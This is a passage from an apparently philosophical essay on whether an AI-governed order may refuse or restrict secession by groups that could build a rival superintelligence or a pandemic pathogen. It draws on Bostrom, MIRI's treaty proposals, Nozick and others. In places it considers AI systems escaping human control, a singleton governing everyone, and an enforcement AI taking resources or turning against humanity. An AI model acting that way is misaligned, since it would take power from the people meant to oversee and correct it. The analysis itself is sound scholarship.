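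Practical limits would not stop secession as early as they do now. Small groups have mostly stayed inside larger states because they could not defend themselves or pay for hospitals and courts. Advanced AI could make a country of five thousand people viable, since machines could do much of the work that now takes a large population. Groups that gave up AI would still face the old limits. Those that kept it would be most able to go on splitting, and they are also the groups the AI-governed order has most reason to worry about.

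Nested secession could also weaken the promises a group made when it left. Lincoln asked who would pay the national debt once every state had gone. Similarly, if the island left under a ban on advanced AI, one of its towns could then secede from the island, and its residents could say they had never agreed to the ban. Lindsay and Wellman offer them some support. They doubt that agreements can morally bind later generations, and say that nobody has a duty to become a monk because their grandmother promised they would. But the order could reply that the ban exists because a rival AI could kill people elsewhere, so it applies to whoever controls the data centre, whatever they agreed to.

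The order could try to limit the total danger by capping the number of exits. This would be hard to defend to the first group it turned away, which might be no more dangerous than the last group it let go. It would also start a rush, since anyone who thought they might want independence one day would have to apply before the cap was reached. Counting every exit equally also makes little sense, because the danger each group adds is what matters. Fifty islands that had closed their data centres might together be less of a threat than one island that had kept its own running. If a group had a working data centre and people who knew how to use it, the order might have grounds to refuse even if nobody else ever asked to leave.

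## Refusing exit because the departing group might build dangerous AI or weapons

An order that does not need the island's land or taxes may still refuse to let it leave because of what the islanders could build afterwards. A small team might engineer a pandemic, and the data centre might be enough to train an AI that nobody could control. Either could kill people all over the world. This is probably the strongest reason for refusing exit, since it applies even if the land has no military value and no other group would follow.

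### A world that one small group could devastate

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than caution.

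Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. In his scenario, governments could have banned nuclear physics, but bored physicists would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery for themselves. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been impossible. Sooner or later people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live under constant surveillance.

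The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

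- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

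Bostrom thinks that giving up dangerous research or changing what people want would offer only partial protection, which leaves two general remedies. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In the extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI analyses the recordings in real time. The second is global governance strong enough to stop states from using destructive technologies and to make each state police its own people.

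Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not claim that the benefits of the remedies outweigh their drawbacks. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

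An AI-governed order could supply both remedies, and a departing group would take its territory out of their reach. Bostrom does not discuss secession, but he considers a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because it values their privacy, in a world where one release of a pathogen could kill billions. He thinks even one such refusal would be unacceptable, and compares the state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The danger would remain even if the islanders as a group meant well, because Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At that rate, a peaceful island of two million would contain at least two. He also argues that the policing has to be in place beforehand, because the warning might come only hours or days before the disaster. If the order dismantled its monitoring when the island left, it might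 not be able to restore the monitoring in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, makes a similar argument about AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, the most likely result is catastrophe if anyone builds a superhuman AI with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

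A country outside the treaty could do damage even without finishing a superintelligence. MIRI points out that such a country could host research that members had banned at home, and that a few scarce experts moving there could greatly speed up its work. Its discoveries could also reduce the number of chips anyone else needed. If members came to doubt that they could stop the country, they might abandon the halt and start racing. MIRI worries particularly about states that leave the treaty, because it expects members to hold most of the world's AI chips.

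How much one exempt territory matters depends on the danger. Bostrom imagines a much worse version of global warming, in which each polluter does a little damage and the world can tolerate a few who escape the rules. But a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen would cause a disaster, so the world could not tolerate any exceptions. MIRI thinks the same is true of superintelligence. The claim that a restriction must be universal is therefore convincing only for dangers that one group could cause alone.

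### How small risks add up

The total danger grows with time as well as with the number of groups outside. Suppose that every departing group survives and, independently of the others, has the same fixed chance, *p*, of causing a worldwide catastrophe in any year. Then the chance that *n* groups cause at least one catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). Over a century, this gives the following results.

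| Yearly chance per group | One group | Fifty groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 9.5% | 99% |
| 0.01% (one in ten thousand) | 1% | 39% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01% | 0.5% |

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* applies the same reasoning to colonies around other stars. A sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculates that in each century, a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of the risks that nobody can defend against.

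A departing group could cause a catastrophe without wanting one. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. If fifty governments each decided honestly whether an experiment was safe, the most optimistic of them would go ahead, and everyone would bear the consequences. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse.

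The arithmetic is correct but proves little without an estimate of *p*, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to make one. Fifty groups are almost certain to cause a catastrophe at the highest rate in the table and very unlikely to at the lowest. To keep the total risk from fifty groups below 1 per cent over a century, the order would have to be sure that each group posed a risk of no more than about two in a million a year.

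The formula's other assumptions matter too. Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology gives every group a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk is one in a million. If the order averages the two rates and then applies the formula to fifty groups, it gets a risk of about 40 per cent over a century. But the same laws of nature apply to all fifty groups, so either they all face the higher rate or none do. The order should instead calculate the risk over the century at each rate and then average the two results, weighted by their probabilities, which gives about 10 per cent.

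The risk may also fall as defences improve. If it began at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every ten years, the total over a century would be about 1.5 per cent for one group and 53 per cent for fifty. These totals are much lower than if the risk stayed constant, but few people would accept a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. So the number of groups is still a serious concern under more realistic assumptions, unless each group's risk starts out tiny.

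### What leaving adds to the risk

These figures measure how dangerous a group is after it leaves, but some of that danger would exist even if it stayed. The islanders already have universities and a data centre, and the two or more people who would like to destroy the world already live among them. Only the extra risk its people would pose outside the order counts against letting the island go. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent outside and 0.08 per cent inside, leaving would add about 1.8 percentage points over a century, rather than 9.5.

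A defender of refusal would say that a superintelligence watching every laboratory and data centre could stop almost any dangerous project inside the order, so nearly all of the risk would come from letting groups leave. This is a good reply if the order watches that closely. A nightwatchman would have to watch dangerous technologies that closely to enforce its few prohibitions well.

But refusal could make the islanders more dangerous, because people who cannot leave openly may start building AI or weapons in secret. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a country is more likely to break an AI treaty if the treaty leaves it too little sovereignty. Finke assumes, though, that members cannot shut down each other's AI projects. A singleton could shut down the islanders' project, so their resentment would matter less under a singleton than under an order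 they could deceive or resist.

The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed support for refusing exit on these grounds, because leaving a treaty may make a weapons programme easier but a state can also pursue one while it remains a member. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop it. But MIRI also describes Iran as pursuing nuclear weapons while still belonging to the treaty.

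Some groups might reduce the danger from AI by leaving. Islanders who left to live without advanced AI, for example, would close a data centre they could have misused had they stayed. But the order would no longer be able to monitor their biology laboratories, so the overall danger could rise or fall.

Defenders can also argue that a small added risk is too much when everyone's life is at stake. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, an extra 1.8 percentage points of risk amounts to almost 150 million expected deaths. Even an added risk of one in a million a year means about 800,000 expected deaths over a century. That seems a lot to risk so that two million people can govern themselves, especially if they are safe and fairly comfortable where they are.

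This reasoning would forbid much more than secession. Someone could attribute a one-in-a-million annual risk to almost any university that teaches genetics, and nobody could show that the figure was wrong. An order that acted on every such number would have to close the universities in its own territory too. If it tolerates a certain level of risk from the people it governs, it needs a reason to be stricter with people who want to leave. Its best reason would be that it can still step in when its own people do something alarming, but may be unable to once a group has left.

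### Banning the capability or banning exit

The arguments so far are reasons to stop people from building a rival capability, but they are reasons to stop people from leaving only if the order could no longer prevent them from building it after they left.

MIRI's draft treaty would let a country leave without permitting it to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think no country should be allowed to build superintelligence, yet their treaty would let any member withdraw after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, the member would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it.

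MIRI may have included the exit clause partly because governments might refuse to sign without one, a reason that would not apply to a superintelligence, which would not need anyone's signature. But MIRI also believes that the rest of the world could contain a country that left. If so, refusing exit is unnecessary whoever is in charge.

Bostrom's argument is similarly limited. He says his hypothesis supports the power to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly opposes and to prevent the most disastrous failures of cooperation between states. It does not support making states cooperate on everything else. So the vulnerable world hypothesis gives an order no reason to keep the island under its taxes, courts or schools. At most, it supports keeping the islanders under a few prohibitions, and a nightwatchman would not impose much else anyway.

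One reply from defenders of refusal is that the forbidden technology may become too easy to make. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, a group would need about 1/59,000 as much compute, and ordinary home computers might eventually be enough. Taking away the islanders' data centre would then only delay them, because they would still have their knowledge.

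Biological weapons may be even harder to control from outside. Bostrom describes a case in which five moderately skilled people, working for a year, could make a pathogen that kills billions. They would not need a large building that outsiders could spot. The order would have to monitor laboratories and people closely, which an independent country might not tolerate.

The order might also be unable to act on what it saw. If a near-equal rival promised to protect the island, destroying an illegal data centre there could start a war between two superintelligences. Refusal is easiest to defend in this situation, because letting the island go could put the capability beyond the order's control.

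An order with an overwhelming lead is in a much better position. MIRI argues that even a coalition of ordinary governments could deter, detect and disrupt AI projects in countries outside it, as long as it controlled the supply of chips. So MIRI thinks a worldwide restriction could survive a single outsider, even though it also thinks a single superintelligence could be fatal. Stopping such projects should be easier for an order run by a superintelligence than for governments, at least when the AI needs a large, conspicuous data centre.

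It could also make some weapons less dangerous before the island leaves. The scientist Michael Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he explains that whether something is such a recipe depends partly on the available defences and the sequence of discoveries. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. If the order developed good vaccines and air filters first, it might have little to fear from the island's biologists.

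However, some recipes may have no defence. Nielsen's most plausible example is a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and spreads through the environment, and he thinks the only protection might be to prevent anyone from developing it. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that destruction will eventually beat any defence, so a malicious superintelligence could defeat a benevolent one, especially if the malicious one did not care about its own survival. The sequel is more optimistic about defence, at least in space. If the pessimistic view is right, an order could not rely on its lead for protection once someone had built a rival AI. It would have to stop every attempt early, which would require good access to the island.

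### The danger from the governing AI

The case for refusal assumes that the AI in charge is safe and means well, which fits awkwardly with MIRI's argument. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, and they do not expect developers to find out before someone builds one. If nobody knows how when the order comes to power, the order is the catastrophe they were trying to prevent, or soon will be. If someone has learned how to make superintelligence safe, the islanders might be able to use the same methods. MIRI's warning about today's methods would then not show that an AI built on the island would probably kill everyone.

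A defender of refusal could answer that a safe method helps only if people use it, and the islanders might not follow it fully. They might also build an AI that does exactly what they tell it and then tell it to do something terrible. Nielsen thinks people focus too much on whether a superintelligence would escape human control, when the basic problem is how much power it gives to whoever directs it. An obedient superintelligence would have been extremely dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s. This reply preserves much of the case for refusal, but it applies equally to an order whose AI obeys a small group of people.

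Even a well-designed order might go wrong later, and Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* adds that any power that enforces limits on everyone else might become corrupt, change its values or cause the catastrophe itself. It suggests that the safest arrangement has enough independent settlements for some to survive a local disaster, but few enough for someone to monitor them all. The argument is about space, but it gives a reason to doubt that every departure only reduces safety.

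Supporters of refusal can reply that an island would offer little protection if the order's AI turned against humanity, because the AI would be unlikely to spare two million people just because they had seceded. A malevolent singleton would not let them go, so a right to leave would protect people only from an order decent enough to respect it. On this view, the islanders should help make the order safer instead of creating another source of danger outside it.

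That argument is persuasive about the worst failures, but an order could go wrong in milder ways. It might slowly become oppressive, discourage new ideas or make a mistake that spreads through everything it runs, while still keeping a promise not to interfere with the island. An independent island could then preserve other ways of living and give people elsewhere something to compare their own lives with, and it would not need a superintelligence to do so. Islanders who closed their data centre could provide most of the same insurance with much less risk to everyone else, so the order would have a weaker case for stopping them from leaving than for stopping islanders who wanted to build their own AI.

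## Allowing exit with a ban on dangerous AI and weapons

If an order could stop the islanders from building a rival AI after they left, it could offer them conditional exit. They could leave provided they never built such an AI, or weapons that could kill large numbers of people elsewhere, and they would govern themselves in everything else.

Supporters of this approach believe that a group may live as it likes if it does not endanger outsiders. But they need a further argument for the ban, because most of the people it restricts would never have hurt anyone. The most detailed such argument comes from a book about private police forces.

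### Nozick's independents

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, set out to show that a state could be legitimate even if some of the people under its power had never consented to it. He imagines people without a government paying private agencies to protect them and to punish anyone who wrongs them. One agency comes to dominate, but a few people, whom he calls independents, refuse to join it and go on enforcing their own rights. Nozick suggests that this might have happened in North America if the settlers had not forced Native Americans off their land and some of them had declined to join the settlers' society. The agency's territory would then have had gaps where the independents lived.

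Borders around the independents would not solve the problem, because the independents might be able to attack across them. Nozick worries that an independent who thinks one of the agency's clients robbed him may punish the wrong person, especially if he identifies thieves by an unreliable method such as reading tea leaves. The question is whether the agency may forbid him to punish its clients, even though he has agreed to nothing and may be right.

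Nozick asks why anyone should forbid a harmful act rather than allow it and make the culprit pay compensation afterwards. One reason is that no payment can make up for some injuries. Another is the fear that allowing such acts would cause. If a stranger told a man, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," the man would spend the month afraid. Other possible victims would be afraid too, and most of them would never receive any money because the stranger would never injure them.

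Nozick then turns to acts that only risk harm. People may stop someone from playing Russian roulette on them, even though the gun will probably not fire, and an unreliable punisher exposes them to a similar risk. They may therefore resist, or hire an agency to resist, any method of punishing them that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair. But they have to tolerate methods roughly as reliable as their own.

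Nozick thinks that everyone, including the independents, has the right to stop dangerous procedures, so the dominant agency claims no special right. But only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement every time. In practice, it alone decides which procedures are safe enough, which gives it something close to a state's monopoly on force.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that the agency may suppress, without compensation, outsiders who set out to violate rights or are reckless about it, but must leave alone those whose methods are about as safe as its own. It may also stop outsiders whose methods carry a moderate risk, but only if it compensates those whom this disadvantages. If an AI-governed order followed the same rules, it would owe nothing to a cult that wanted to kill everyone, and it could not impose a ban on a group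 that was as good at making AI safe as the order was.

The reasons for forbidding some acts in advance apply strongly to a rival AI. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick also considers letting people do risky things if they have enough insurance to cover the damage, but no insurer could cover human extinction.

### Dangerous acts and growing power

Nozick's reasoning supports a narrower ban than an order might want. He concludes that the dominant agency could not also forbid people to join a rival agency on the grounds that the rival might one day grow stronger and attack. He compares two countries. One is building up its army and might attack its neighbour within ten years. The other has begun the countdown to using a new device that has the same chance of conquering its neighbour. Nozick thinks the neighbour may attack to stop the device but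 not to stop the growth of the army, because the army will do harm only if someone later makes a wrong decision.

An AI that might escape its makers' control resembles the device, because switching it on could cause a disaster without any further decision to do wrong. A virus that might leak from a laboratory resembles the device for the same reason. An AI that reliably obeyed the islanders would be more like the army. Under Nozick's principle, the order could forbid the AI that might escape, but it could forbid the obedient one only if the islanders already planned to use it against others.

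Nozick considers the objection that people who wait until someone does wrong may by then be too weak to stop it. He still thinks they must wait if the other side has good reasons for what it is doing and has not committed itself to any wrong. But he was writing about protective agencies and countries' armies, and a superintelligence could do far more harm than most of those. A supporter of conditional exit can reasonably accept his principle for armies and reject it for an obedient superintelligence. The case for banning one must then rest on how much damage a single bad decision could do, an argument Nozick does not make.

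### What the agency owes the people it restricts

Nozick's principle of compensation says that if a ban disadvantages people by stopping them from doing things that "only might harm others", the people it protects must make up for the disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can know that in advance, and Nozick asks why the driver should bear the full burden of other people's ignorance. Losing the right to drive is a serious handicap where almost everyone drives. The people made safer by the ban owe the driver enough to get around by other means, minus what running a car would have cost. If taxis cost $6,000 a year and a car would have cost $4,000, they owe $2,000.

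Those who impose a ban owe nothing to a person they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but can make a living in another way. What they owe depends on whether the ban leaves someone at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation, not on whether he could have done better without it.

Nozick thinks that people who have to give up a risky activity can claim compensation for what they lose under the ban, but not everything that frightened neighbours would pay. In his view, their bargaining position is similar to that of a protection racket, whose customers are no better off than if the racketeers did not exist. So if the islanders started an AI project only to sell a promise to cancel it, the order would owe them nothing. This removes much of the reward for using a data centre as a threat.

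The principle is very demanding when the restriction is severe. Nozick applies it to detaining people because they seem likely to commit crimes. If the public may do this at all, he writes, it might have to house them in a fenced and guarded area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. The public would know it had provided enough when other people tried to get themselves sent there. He uses the example to show what preventive detention would cost if the people who benefited from it paid for it properly, not to recommend such places, and he thinks little if any preventive detention would be permissible. Islanders under a permanent ban would be much freer than detainees, but they too would be restricted because of what they might do.

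Having to compensate those a ban restricts is supposed to discourage unnecessary bans, because people will not want to pay for a ban that makes them only slightly safer. This safeguard might fail under a superintelligence, which could make an order so rich that it could afford to compensate people for bans that did almost no good.

Nozick also discusses activities that are dangerous only when many people do them. He thinks that in a world without government, nobody has the right to choose who may continue. But if the aim is only to bring the total danger below some level, those who want protection could pay enough people to accept restrictions, and the people who might be paid would have a reason to undercut each other. Suppose fifty islands each wanted a modest AI project and the world could safely tolerate ten. The order could pay forty islands to give up their projects, starting with those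 that asked for the least. This would be fairer than banning whichever islands applied last. It would not help if even one project was too dangerous to allow.

### Objections from Rothbard and Varden

Nozick was replying to anarchists, above all the economist Murray Rothbard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick, Rothbard objected that even the smallest state violates people's rights, because it taxes them and uses force to suppress or control rival protective agencies. The taxation charge is easier for Nozick to answer, because his minimal state funds itself through its clients' fees, which it sets high enough to cover the compensation it owes.

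The charge about force is harder to answer. Rothbard would agree that people may defend themselves against aggressors, but an independent who has attacked nobody seems to have a right to be left alone. Nozick's answer depends on what kind of right this is. A property rule forbids anyone to build on a woman's garden without her permission, whatever they offer, while a liability rule lets them build on it without asking so long as they pay for her loss. The entry interprets Nozick as giving the independents only the protection of a liability rule. It says this is hard to reconcile with the rest of his book, where he treats people's rights over their property and labour as rights to decide what is done with them. He even writes that allowing people to cross others' boundaries for a fee "embodies the use of persons as means".

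The best reply is that forbidding a dangerous act is different from taking a garden. Someone who takes a garden gains something he would not have had if its owner had never existed, whereas the agency's clients gain only the safety they would have had if the independent had never existed. They are therefore not using him for their own benefit, which makes compensation without consent much easier to accept. But if the islanders could not build anything dangerous, Rothbard's objection would apply in full, and paying them would not make the ban legitimate.

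*Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* (Varden 2009) argues that Nozick cannot rely on compensation, because it either plays no real part in his account of the right to a fair procedure or plays a part that conflicts with his belief that political authority must come from people's voluntary acts. This is a serious problem in the island case. If building an AI would violate outsiders' rights, the order may forbid it and seems to owe the islanders nothing. If building it would violate nobody's rights, the order may not forbid it, even if it gives the islanders a payment they never agreed to.

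Nozick considers a similar dilemma and says it leaves out a possibility, that people may have a right to forbid something only if they compensate the people they stop from doing it. He thinks this gives proper weight to two facts, that the activity is dangerous to others and that this particular person might never have harmed anyone, rather than splitting the difference between two views, one of which must be right. This is a good answer when nobody can tell in advance which people are dangerous, because it spreads the burden of that ignorance over everyone who benefits from the ban.

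Nozick's theory is less convincing about who gets to impose the ban. Varden also criticises it as arbitrary and asymmetrical, and relations between the island and the order would certainly be asymmetrical. The islanders might sincerely believe that the order's superintelligence is the greater danger, but they would be too weak to forbid it and compensate the order. Nozick accepts that the stronger party's judgement prevails, and says that strength does not make it right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that he says nothing about constitutional limits on his dominant protective agency, which would face too little competition to keep it honest. An order with an overwhelming lead would face even less competition.

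Varden suggests that Nozick could have answered the anarchists by giving up the idea that individuals have a natural right to enforce their own rights. Only a state could then enforce anyone's rights without wronging others, and it would not need each person's consent. This would strengthen the case for a ban if the order were a genuine public authority, but not if it were merely the strongest party, such as a superintelligence controlled by one company. The islanders could also reply that they are setting up their own public authority.

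### A galaxy without AI

Unlike Nozick, who was writing about people with ordinary weapons, the LessWrong writer kh had superintelligence in mind. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* asks anyone who lets AI outgrow humanity ("fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly) to give every living person the option of moving to a galaxy where advanced AI is banned forever. The settlers would live on a planet as similar as possible to Earth before advanced AI, with institutions close to today's. Nothing outside could affect them, and they probably could not see what was happening elsewhere. One way to arrange this would be to choose a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe hid everyone else from view, and to keep the settlers frozen until the galaxy was ready.

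The galaxy would still contain an AI to enforce the ban. This AI would have to stay ahead of the settlers' abilities forever, but it would do nothing except uphold the ban. It would not intervene if the settlers became fascist, ran a vast torture operation, or were about to wipe themselves out with an engineered pathogen.

This is an unusually strict form of non-interference, but even an AI that enforced only one prohibition would have a great deal of discretion over what humans could become. It would have to decide whether people could add electronic parts to their brains until the parts did most of the thinking. kh would like humans to be able to grow much more intelligent if they do it slowly and carefully, and doubts that anyone can write a rule for this in advance. A ban that lasted only 100 or 1,000 years would be easier to define and would let the settlers' descendants reconsider.

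Under the proposal, AI should also influence people's thinking as little as possible before they choose, and any earlier manipulation should be undone. Ideally, the version of each person from before advanced AI would make the decision. This is more demanding than a ban on campaigning during a waiting period, since an AI that people have lived with for years may have shaped their wishes without campaigning.

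If the isolation works in both directions, an AI built in such a galaxy could never reach outsiders, so the ban cannot be justified as protecting them. Neither Nozick's argument about risk nor the argument that a single exception could doom everyone applies. The most natural alternative justification is that the settlers agreed to the ban when they chose to live in a place where nobody could build advanced AI. They may also need it to protect them from each other, since one settler's AI could kill all the rest. But one settler's pathogen could do the same, and the enforcement AI would allow that, so the justification has to rest mainly on consent.

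Consent works well for the people who move but not for their children, who would live under a ban they had never accepted, in a galaxy they could not leave. A time limit on the ban would help later generations, though not the early ones. The order could also let the settlers end the ban by a very large majority after several generations, which would endanger nobody outside the galaxy. On an island on Earth, an AI could reach outsiders, so the order would have a reason to uphold the ban even if every islander wanted to end it.

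Some people doubt that an enforcement AI would keep to its job, because it might develop other interests and take most of the galaxy's resources. kh replies that anyone who trusts an AI to govern everything else has little reason to doubt that it could do this too. That is a fair answer to people who favour an AI-governed order, but it should not reassure people who want to leave because they distrust one. kh shares their distrust, and sees a less than 1 per cent chance that things go well enough for each person to receive a fair share of the universe. The proposal is partly a test, since an AI that could not protect one fragile human society for trillions of years should not be governing the others.

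### Archipelago

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a less isolated arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown chain of islands and lets any group of like-minded people found a community there under its own rules. A central government does a few things the communities cannot do for themselves. It keeps an army to stop them from invading each other, and it can act against a community that harms others from a distance, for instance by emitting carbon that warms the planet. It also protects communities from outside media they do not want, and makes sure children learn about other places to live and can leave.

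Alexander was writing about human communities, but his rule on carbon rests on the same principle as a ban on rival AI, that a community may do what it likes until the effects reach others. The comparison is limited because carbon does its damage gradually, and a government can measure emissions before they become disastrous. The order would have to act against a dangerous AI before it did any damage.

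The archipelago also avoids some of the hardest questions about secession because its islands were empty, so nobody took land from a country that wanted to keep it. People can leave any community, but the central rules apply on every island. On Earth, a departing group under a similar authority would be largely self-governing but not fully independent. That might satisfy people who want their own laws, but it would not satisfy those who object to the authority itself.

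Alexander and kh differ most on the treatment of children. Alexander's central government protects a child's chance to leave, so its officials must be able to reach children in every community. The enforcement AI in the isolated galaxy would never enter anyone's home for that purpose, but a child born there would have nowhere to go. An order that let the island leave could offer a compromise by promising to admit any islander who wanted to come back, which would require very little power on the island itself.

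### Terms for the island

Suppose the islanders want to live without advanced AI. The order would forbid them to train or run it, and would limit what they could use the data centre for. It would also forbid work on pathogens that could start a pandemic. This list of restrictions is short, although it is difficult to decide exactly where to set the limits and who would inspect the laboratories.

Under Nozick's principle, the order would owe the first generation little or nothing for the ban on AI, because it would take away nothing they wanted. The limits on biology could harm them more. If they had to close laboratories that would have developed vaccines, they could be worse protected against disease than people elsewhere, and the order would owe them vaccines or the means to get them. Some islanders might refuse medicines designed by AI. Nozick lets people turn down compensation, but the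 order would do better to offer something they could accept, such as money for human researchers working on safer projects. kh sees a similar difficulty in giving the settlers new technologies or science textbooks, because each gift would change the life they had moved to protect.

Defence is the form of compensation closest to Nozick's own case. His protective agency leaves independents unable to punish its clients, so it has to protect them from those clients. It does not have to protect them from each other, because they can still do that themselves. A ban on advanced AI and powerful weapons would leave the islanders unable to resist both the order's own people and other departed groups that had broken their promises. By the same reasoning, the order would owe them protection against both.

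The other islanders, who want to build their own AI, would be under the same ban but would lose far more by it. They could not demand payment for every use they might have made of a superintelligence. If the order let nobody else build one either, they would not be at a disadvantage in that respect. But people elsewhere would benefit from the order's AI, perhaps through cures for most diseases and very cheap energy. To bring the islanders up to the normal standard, the order would owe them a share of its discoveries, minus what they would have spent on their own research. If equivalent medicines cost $5 billion a year and the island's own AI research would have cost $2 billion, the order would owe $3 billion.

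The islanders would also need some assurance that the order would keep compensating them, because they would have given up the AI and weapons that might have let them enforce the bargain. Nozick admits that his agency might fail to provide the compensation it owes, and assumes that people will generally do what morality requires. It would be safer for the order to provide as much of the compensation as possible before the islanders disarmed. It could build medicine factories on the island, hand over the designs and train people to run them, so that nobody's health depended on future deliveries.

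Compensation in advance cannot solve the problem for islanders who want their own AI because they distrust the one that governs everyone else. Medicines and defence would protect them, but both would come from the AI they wanted to escape. The order could let them run weaker AI that posed little danger to outsiders, or help them check what its own AI was doing, and either might reduce their distrust. If neither did, no compensation would give them what they left for, and they could say that the order had granted them independence but still made the most important decision for them, which was what AI they could run.

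## The objection that such conditions empty the right to secede

Critics of conditional exit could go further and say that islanders who left under a ban on advanced AI would not really have seceded. Five main arguments support this claim. Some count against almost any lasting condition, while an order could answer others by choosing its conditions carefully. Philosophers developed most of the underlying ideas by thinking about citizens and states, and a few have since applied them to superintelligence, though without secession in mind.

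### Who has the final say

A state claims a monopoly on coercion within its borders and the right to represent its people abroad, as the philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*. Secession is supposed to transfer both to the departing group. Suppose the order keeps a permanent power to enter any building on the island and destroy whatever it considers dangerous. The islanders may have a flag and a parliament, but the order can overrule the parliament by force. Critics would say the islanders have only autonomy within the order, which governments often offer groups to stop them from seceding.

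An obvious reply is that sovereignty does not include a right to endanger other people. Pettit compares peoples with individuals. A person's basic liberties are the ones that everyone can exercise at the same time, so they do not include injuring others. Similarly, a people's "sovereign liberties" do not include attacking other peoples (except perhaps in retaliation), using up shared fish stocks or spreading bacteria that resist antibiotics. They would not include building an AI that could kill people abroad either. Sovereignty has sometimes been understood more broadly. The Westphalian treaties of the seventeenth century let rulers do more or less as they wished inside their own territory, but few people would now defend so broad a right for a government that could start a pandemic.

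This reply shows that the islanders have no right to build a dangerous AI, but it does not show that the order may keep inspectors on the island for ever. A man has no right to poison his neighbour's well, but that does not entitle the neighbour to move into his house to watch him. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that power exercised through the algorithms behind search engines and social media can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Preventing a catastrophe is a justified end, but the order would still have to meet the other two standards.

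Existing states accept limits on their weapons and remain sovereign. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. But their governments chose to join and can withdraw, and the inspectors do not destroy what they find. Pettit also thinks it matters whether a state endorsed the limits, as it does by signing a treaty, or had them forced on it.

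The islanders might agree to the order's conditions, but how much their agreement counts depends on what would have happened if they had refused. If the order was entitled to keep them in, its offer gives them an extra option. But if they already had a claim-right to leave without conditions, the order is making them accept conditions to get something it owes them.

The argument from final authority is therefore convincing against a general power to override the island's government, but much less convincing against a ban that covers only rival AI. Under the ban, the islanders would still control their taxes, courts, schools and immigration, which is most of what separatists in places like Quebec have wanted.

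### Who decides what counts as dangerous AI

Even a ban on one thing can expand if the AI-governed order decides what the ban covers. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes an AI-free galaxy and accepts that the AI enforcing the ban would have to make "very many subtle interpretation decisions". Each such decision could close a laboratory or a business on the island.

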